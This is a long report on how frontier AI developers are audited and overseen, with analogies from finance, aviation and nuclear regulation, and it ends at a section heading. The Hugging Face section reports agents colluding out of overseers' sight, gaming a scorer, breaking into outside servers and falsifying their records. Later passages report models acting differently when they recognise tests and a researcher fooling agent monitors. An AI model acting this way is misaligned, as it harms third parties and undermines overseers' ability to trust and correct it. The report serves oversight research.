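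The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived an auditor that may have wanted to be honest. PIP needed its quality system certified to sell breast implants in the EU, and TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified it from 1997. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the silicone and falsify the records. Its auditors mainly checked documents and procedures and did not test the implants. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants.

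TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that testing implants was not its job. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU rules now require surprise visits to makers of medical devices at least once every five years. An AI developer could similarly prepare a model or its paperwork for a scheduled audit, even if the auditor were more independent.

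Boeing's own employees certified parts of the 737 MAX for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA lets aircraft makers select staff for this work because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all itself. The 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In a simulator test during the plane's design, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay that Boeing's analysis treated as catastrophic. A US House committee reported in 2020 that at least four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew of this test and that none of them told the agency. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

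These employees depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had faced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over who does this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing's arrangements in 2024 found that managers had less room to interfere but could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. The closest equivalent in AI is the internal team that checks a developer's controls under the White House Accord. Embedded evaluators are better protected if another organisation employs them.

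### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron, Congress did little to reduce auditors' dependence on their clients. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the SEC also wanted companies to change their audit firm regularly, but Congress did not require it. The Act mainly made it more likely that poor audits would be exposed, by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers auditors, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years.

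There is good evidence that these inspections helped. Some countries would not let the board inspect local auditors who had clients listed in the United States. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with ones the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and had clients who manipulated their earnings less. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

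Neither study assigned inspections at random, and countries that refuse foreign inspectors may differ in other ways. But the two studies reached similar conclusions using different methods. In both, the audited companies still paid for their audits, so raising the chance of exposure seems to help even when the conflict of interest remains.

In 2024 the board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% a year earlier. The rate for the four largest US firms fell from 26% to 20%. Such a deficiency means the auditor signed off without enough evidence, though the company's accounts may have been right. Inspectors choose many audits because they expect problems, so the average audit is probably better than these figures suggest.

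Auditors can also cheat the inspectors. Several KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from current and former board employees, and reviewed the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 over this and over cheating in staff training exams. A body that inspects AI auditors would also have to keep secret which audits it plans to inspect.

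The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI could expose a careless auditor's mistakes long before a catastrophe did. In financial auditing, PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with accounting standards that took decades to develop. Without such mature standards, inspectors of AI audits could check whether an auditor ran the tests it described and reported them fully, but would find it harder to tell whether those were the right tests.

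### Algorithm audits that the law already requires

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use software to score or rank job applicants to have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares the rates at which the software selects each group. If it picks 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum and does not require the employer to fix anything.

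*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance about five months after the law took effect, and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. This does not prove that the rest broke the law. The law applies only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law did not cover it, or might have received a bad report and hidden it.

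Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more. The city also relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants could hardly complain about software they did not know an employer was using. *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints.

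*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, also concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Officials struggled to spot violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The website AI Audits USA reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. As in Gujarat, a second check found much more than the first, but here the city had done the first check.

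New York's experience mainly shows the risks of voluntary audits and vague duties. Laws for frontier AI avoid part of the problem, because a developer cannot easily dispute whether it meets their revenue and computing thresholds. California's current system is more exposed because its audits are voluntary, so the published ones could make the industry look safer than it is.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what Illinois plans. Since 2023 it has required online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with each of its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates. If the report is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it will not. The European Commission receives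 the report, and the public sees a version without confidential details.

The first reports appeared in late 2024, and many found breaches of particular duties. Auditors were therefore willing to publicly criticise the companies that pay them, which counts against the most cynical view of the company-pays model. However, this doesn't show that they reported everything. Many of the Act's duties are general, such as taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. An auditor can be strict about whether a platform published a required contact address but still be lenient when judging whether its measures against election interference were effective.

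The Act bans fees that depend on the result, limits a firm to ten consecutive years of these audits, and stops it from selling related services to the platform for a year before and after the audit. The firm can still do other work for the same company. EY audits the accounts of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and also carried out their first platform audits. The Act also doesn't require anyone to repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests, so there are no figures like Gujarat's for how often the reports are wrong. The Commission investigates platforms separately, and fined X €120 million in December 2025 after a two-year investigation.

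### What AI evaluators report about pressure

AI evaluators have been unusually open about the pressure they face. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. A METR employee told state senators much the same thing.

METR takes no money from companies for assessing risk, but they give it free computing and access to their models. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators spent them on a model from the same family as the one that had taken part in the attack. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that free access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, that it shares a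 research centre with some of their staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. A ban on company fees would not affect any of these ties.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the fullest account of how such ties can shape a published assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their best internal models and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored them. The companies could not veto the public report, but METR made several concessions to keep good relationships with them:

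- A company could withdraw without the public learning of it, at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise confidential details, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR had a fairly high bar for objecting to these removals.
- It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions.
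- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

A careful auditor might drop a weak and unimportant claim anyway. The right to withdraw quietly is more worrying, because a company that expected a bad report could leave, and readers would see results only for companies with less to hide. All four companies stayed in this case. METR also published the uncomfortable conclusion that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations of their own without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that would be hard to stop. It stands by its findings and says future assessments need clearer rules on disclosure.

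METR's terms have improved since its early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. By 2026 it could publish a report on four companies without their approval, but that June it still needed OpenAI's approval to publish a post about a single model.

Developers can also limit what a report covers, without editing it, by giving evaluators less time for tests. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four, according to NPR, and reduced the scope of its work. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator,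 said that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Readers of SecureBio's report can at least see how little time SecureBio had, because the standard requires evaluators to disclose such conditions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. Uncertain funding adds to the imbalance. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model, and no one has settled who should pay them.

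This testimony describes pressure on evaluators but doesn't prove that any of them has hidden a serious danger. Nobody has re-checked AI evaluations as was done with audits in Gujarat, so the rate of false or softened reports is unknown. Evaluators who disclose their conflicts may also be more honest than those who don't.

### Which remedies the AI laws contain

The table compares the remedies from Gujarat with their closest equivalents in the AI laws and proposals.

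| Remedy in Gujarat | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses the auditor | The EU's AI Office picks its own outside experts; California's panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors |
| A central fund pays a flat fee | California and Illinois ban fees that depend on the result, but the developer can still pay |
| A second team repeats a random sample of tests | No direct equivalent; the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment |
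| Accurate auditors earn more | California can remove auditors from its registry; the FRONTIER Act would revoke the licence of one that wrongly approved a model |

Most of these laws regulate the auditor's conflicts of interest. AB 1405, for example, has rules on former staff and on auditors reviewing their own work. Such rules are useful, but auditors in Gujarat also faced limits on repeat work and the threat of decertification, and they still reported false readings. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't solve the problem in the opening example either, because the audit firm already receives the same fee for this year's report whatever it finds, and worries about losing next year's contract.

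Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, and funding the system with public money and industry fees. This would suit AI better than choosing entirely at random, which could send a cybersecurity firm to assess biological risks. But it would also give whoever makes the appointments a good deal of power, and an official who wanted favorable reports could choose lenient auditors.

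The most obvious gap is the lack of random re-checks. A regulator could keep a copy of the exact model an auditor tested and, after the auditor had finished, choose a few of the tests for a second team to repeat. The copy would let both teams test the same model even if the developer had since changed it. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators proposed something similar in an open letter. They want developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff, so that one group's silence would not keep a problem hidden.

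Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Re-checking an audit would expose an auditor who reported a test falsely, but not one who agreed with the developer to run only easy tests. Catching that would take a second team free to choose its own tests.

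## Can outsiders see and understand enough?

An honest auditor who is free to choose its own tests may still miss a danger in a part of the company it never sees. To judge a developer as a whole, an overseer needs access to:

- **Models**, including unreleased ones and versions without safeguards, which show what a released model could do if someone got past its protections.
- **Training records**, which show whether a model misbehaved earlier and whether the company ran any training that it did not mention.
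- **Internal use**, because a company's own staff often give its AI agents wider permissions than customers can.
- **Incident logs**, which record what went wrong in practice and how quickly anyone noticed.
- **Staff**, who can explain how the company makes decisions when its written policy is vague or inconvenient.

Testing a released product reveals little of this. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an accurate test can give the wrong picture of a company. The auditor may test the best-behaved model while the company runs a riskier one internally. The developer may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of software that chains many steps together. A company may protect its public product well but guard the model's weights poorly, so a thief could steal them and run the model without its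 safeguards.

Someone testing only Anthropic's public products could not have measured how much its unreleased models sped up its AI development. METR studied the company's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed its employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that Anthropic had not released the models behind the speed-up.

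The access also let METR question Anthropic's risk assessment. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its argument but cannot check its facts.

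Even when outside reviewers have deep access, the public has to take much on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's many redactions to METR's work on the speed-up in its AI development make that work harder for others to check. He said that revealing the causes would expose commercial secrets and show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

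### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). How much an auditor can see largely determines which level an audit can reach. The table describes the levels, with very uncertain estimates of their cost.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few internal documents | The system has no glaring problem | Abilities that only skilled probing brings out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
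| AAL-2, moderate | Months; several systems, samples of training logs, past incidents and interviews | The company followed its policies in the areas examined and did not cherry-pick its test results | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; every model, the training data and authority to examine anything | The company has no major hidden training run and no significant safety gap | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools or involves several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
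| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several audit teams and short-notice inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer says that it tested a model for hacking ability and released it only after the model passed. An AAL-1 auditor runs some of its own hacking tests and largely accepts the developer's account of the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, interviews the people who approved the release and confirms that customers are using the same model that was tested. An AAL-3 auditor watches the training and the release decision as they happen. An AAL-4 auditor could also rule out a second, secret version of the model.

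Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, an assumption TÜV Rheinland also made about the breast implant maker PIP.

AAL-3 is at least very difficult today, and AAL-4 is infeasible, partly because auditors cannot yet reliably account for how a company uses its computing power. If a developer had 500,000 AI chips and an auditor could explain 95% of their use, the developer could still secretly train a substantial model on the remaining 25,000. AAL-4 would require hardware that can prove what it ran, and tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps the developer's model secret from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests secret from the developer,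 but only on small models outside normal use.

AAL-3 also faces organisational obstacles, because someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit and an oversight body would have to be able to inspect it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

### The attack on Hugging Face

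The Hugging Face attack led to the largest outside inquiry so far into AI misbehaviour. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July some began leaving each other messages in a shared software store. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, using login details they had found online and flaws in its systems to run their own code on its servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and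 collaboration* (2026) concludes that they did this mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The agents believed the scorer would read a record of their actions and fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had already worked out.

The agents' recorded reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of those already active on the message board joined in anyway. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. About 7% of the agents also falsified parts of the record of their actions, though all the cases METR saw were small experiments. These agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

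### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the inquiry. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits.

On the first visit, OpenAI gave METR records of about 80 agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. The full message board arrived late on the last day. On the second visit, the investigators tried to trace messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, and found that their records lacked most of the relevant activity. OpenAI later estimated that they had about 30% of that activity. For the third visit, it provided a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 records. Using these, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact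 action that produced them.

The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified records. If they had stopped after two days, they would have missed this and seen less than a third of the activity. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it had no obligation to.

The investigators could not read all 1,300 records themselves. If the average record ran to two million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need almost a century of full-time work. They used $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to have its model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

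The AI readers produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made many mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another described an agent's change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation", and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said that the field was using flawed tools "to supplement completely inadequate human time". METR replies in its report that people alone could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

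The investigators could not rule out that:

- GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them or deliberately slanted its analysis
- some agents falsified records too subtly for anyone to notice
- agents deleted or changed messages before OpenAI copied the message board
- other models played a small part in the attack
- agents made rare but more serious attempts to deceive people

The agreed scope left out other important questions. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May.

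METR had already said that, for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR spoke to nine researchers and eventually received nearly complete records. However, it could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated, and it did not study how training had produced the behaviour. Its inquiry therefore explains what the agents did much better than why they were inclined to do it.

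### Staff and money

The EU unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff just before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The whole AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on other subjects, such as promoting European AI. That year the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety.

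The UK AI Security Institute has more resources than METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known private evaluators. In 2025 it reported having more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, while METR and Apollo each had no more than a few dozen employees. METR received a $17 million grant in 2024, all of which would be needed to pay for the credits in about 42 inquiries like the one at OpenAI. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in mid-2025. It already uses 20% of its computing power to monitor its own systems, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

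An overseer can check a sample of a developer's work instead of repeating all of it, so it does not need to match the developer's staff. But it does need people with many skills. According to Jefferson Public Radio, guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology call for experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health, and for scrutiny of the incentives inside AI companies. A unit of 36 might have only one or two people in some of these fields, and could lose the ability to judge a whole class of risk if one of them took a job in industry.

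A regulator's office move in the United States shows how much experienced staff can matter. In 1983, the regulator of savings institutions moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its supervisors left rather than move. A 2021 study by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the institutions these supervisors had overseen then took more risks and failed more often than comparable ones elsewhere. The law had not changed, so the loss of supervisors is the most likely explanation.

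### What the UK institute gets by agreement

The UK institute depends on developers' consent for access, which has been uneven. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet allowed this. In 2025 TIME reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the public could use it.

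When developers do cooperate, they can give the institute more access than ordinary users get. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had provided unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the system that monitors users' requests. Testers could switch off individual protections to see which ones were effective.

This access led to changes. OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of them led to engineering fixes. The tests covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Anthropic said the same month that one weakness the institute found had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than only patch them.

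These are the best-documented cases of the institute's influence, but the accounts come from the companies, which benefit from appearing cooperative. They also describe repairs the companies were willing to make, and neither company said it had cancelled or postponed a release because of the institute's findings. The institute can therefore improve safeguards when a developer wants help, but there is little evidence of what happens when fixing a problem would be expensive.

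### Models that recognise a test

Deeper access also matters because AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. An evaluator would see it misbehave in only 2% of tests, and could conclude that it is five times safer than it is.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models a mixture of test material and real conversations, and asked which was which. Across random pairs of one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 92%.

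Other experiments have found that models behave differently when they recognise a test. After OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, its rate of covert action in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often. When the researchers altered its reasoning so that it no longer identified the situation as a test, it acted covertly more often, so the training was probably less effective than it had appeared.

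Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test. That figure leaves out any cases in which the model suspected a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of the model, because it mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real inclinations without substantial further work.

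A model that recognises a test does not always behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were in a test and spent days trying to cheat it. They also adapted to what they predicted the scorer would check, which is another reason not to accept a good score without further checks.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by studying what models do in real work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR's assessment of four companies gave little weight to tests of models' inclinations and drew instead on real incidents, including some that the companies had reported privately. METR found that agents struggling with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

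An overseer can also test a company's controls without relying on a model to misbehave. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so an AI whose reasoning they can read would have found evading them much harder. Both methods require records and access that a company would not give to an ordinary customer.

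### Permanent inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

US nuclear regulators have kept inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Most plants have at least two. The company that runs the plant must give them offices and the same access as its own employees, and its staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can compare the paperwork with what they see on an ordinary day, and they already know the plant when something goes wrong.

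But an inspector can work at a plant for years without noticing a serious problem. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside. The damage had built up over several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

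Banks can also hide things from inspectors who work in the same building. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades run from its London office, although its main federal supervisor had about 65 examiners assigned to the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld important information from the examiners, and that they had not followed up on warnings in reports they did receive, including breaches of the bank's own risk limits.

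Despite such failures, closer supervision seems to help on average. In 2020, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared US banks that were similar in size but received different amounts of attention, because supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. Banks that received more attention made less risky loans and had steadier earnings, but did not grow more slowly or make less profit. Because the study measures how much attention supervisors gave, it cannot isolate the effect of having them permanently on site.

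The main danger of permanent presence is that inspectors come to see things as their hosts do. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failures before the financial crisis. He found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks, and one employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The evidence from factories is more systematic. A 2016 study by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill of nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers around the world found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Some of the difference may reflect factories fixing problems between visits, although the study took their earlier records into account.

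The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits an inspector to seven years at one plant, which is long enough to learn how it works. AI overseers might need shorter postings because they share offices and professional circles with the people they assess. If METR moved its six employees at Anthropic to another developer a few at a time, the team would keep some knowledge of Anthropic, but the companies would worry more that evaluators will carry their secrets to competitors.

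## Do powers to order and punish change what companies do?

An overseer who finds a danger still has to get the company to fix it. Economists usually analyse this with a condition Gary Becker set out in 1968. A penalty deters a company if the chance of punishment, multiplied by the size of the penalty, exceeds what the company would gain by breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion could earn an extra $200 million by skipping tests it had promised and releasing a model a month early. If the chance of punishment is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $800 million to make this unprofitable. A $3 million fine would not deter the company even if punishment were certain. A fine of 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion, would be enough because its expected cost is $375 million. But if the chance of punishment fell to 10%, the expected cost would drop to $150 million, and skipping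 the tests would be profitable again.

### Fines in minutes of revenue

New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models. How much these fines matter to a company depends on its revenue, and AI companies' revenues have grown very quickly. Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion in September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), though the two companies calculate it differently.

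| Penalty | At $50 billion a year (OpenAI) | At $81 billion a year (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | 11 minutes of revenue | 6 minutes |
| $3 million fine | 32 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Fine of 3% of a year's revenue | $1.5 billion, or 11 days | $2.4 billion, or 11 days |
| 30 days without any sales | $4.1 billion | $6.7 billion |

The figure for Anthropic may be a little high for a typical year. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion from July to September, which is about $67 billion a year. The company also warns in its filing that growth could slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). At $67 billion a year, a $1 million fine would still equal less than eight minutes of revenue.

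Fast growth also weakens the EU's percentage fine, because the AI Act bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to a leaked prospectus cited by Business Today. The maximum fine on that revenue would be about $138 million, or 15 hours of sales at October's rate. The cap will rise steeply once 2026 becomes the preceding year, but it will still lag behind what any company growing this fast can gain.

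An order to stop selling a model works differently because it takes away the gain itself. Lost revenue overstates the cost to the company, which would save on computing while the model was offline and could keep selling its other models. But some customers would move to a rival and not come back. An order also needs a penalty for violations. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day for violating an emergency order would be less than 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue, so the threat of prison for anyone who wilfully broke the order would probably matter more.

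The condition leaves out other reasons to obey, such as reputation, employees' own views and the fear of stricter laws. It also assumes that managers know the odds, but a company that has never faced enforcement can only guess. The best available evidence on how AI developers react to enforcement comes from Europe's data protection authorities, which are independent of government and have acted against developers since 2023.

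### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The regulator suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training models on personal data, did not tell people about it properly and did nothing to check users' ages. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company responded by blocking access from Italy and offering to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

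The Garante's board met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April. Six days later, its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures for OpenAI to carry out. The authority gave the company until 30 April to complete the first seven and promised to suspend the ban once it had done so. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had completed them, and Italians could use ChatGPT again the same day.

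OpenAI made several changes in those four weeks. It published an explanation of how it trains its models on personal data, and created a form for people to object to this use or ask for their data to be deleted. It let users stop it from training on their conversations. It also dropped its claim that its contract with users justified the training, and relied instead on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that gives people the right to object. New users had to enter a date of birth, and OpenAI blocked those whose answer put them under 13.

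OpenAI applied the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, and ANSA (2023) reported that some of the new information also went to people outside Europe. The Italian order almost certainly caused most of this. ChatGPT had been available for four months without these protections, the Garante specifically asked for them, and OpenAI introduced them when its return to the Italian market depended on them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) partly attributes OpenAI's broader changes, such as setting up a European office, to the investigations that other authorities opened that spring.

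But the order let OpenAI continue its main practice, training models on personal data from the internet, and did not require it to retrain the models it already had. OpenAI also had no reliable way to make ChatGPT stop repeating a false statement about someone. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that OpenAI said it was still researching this and offered people a form and an email address in the meantime. The age check relied on whatever birth date the user typed.

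OpenAI was slower with the two measures that it could complete after ChatGPT was back online. It was supposed to agree an information campaign with the Garante and run it on television, on radio, in newspapers and online. Without consulting the Garante, it placed notices in two newspapers and counted an interview with its chief technology officer as part of the campaign. The Garante objected, and later said the company's revised plans were below expectations. OpenAI also had to introduce stronger age checks, but it chose an outside supplier, Yoti, only on 29 September 2023, the day before the checks were due. OpenAI had less reason to hurry once the ban was lifted, and the Garante did not restore the ban over these delays, although it could have.

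### The fine that a court annulled

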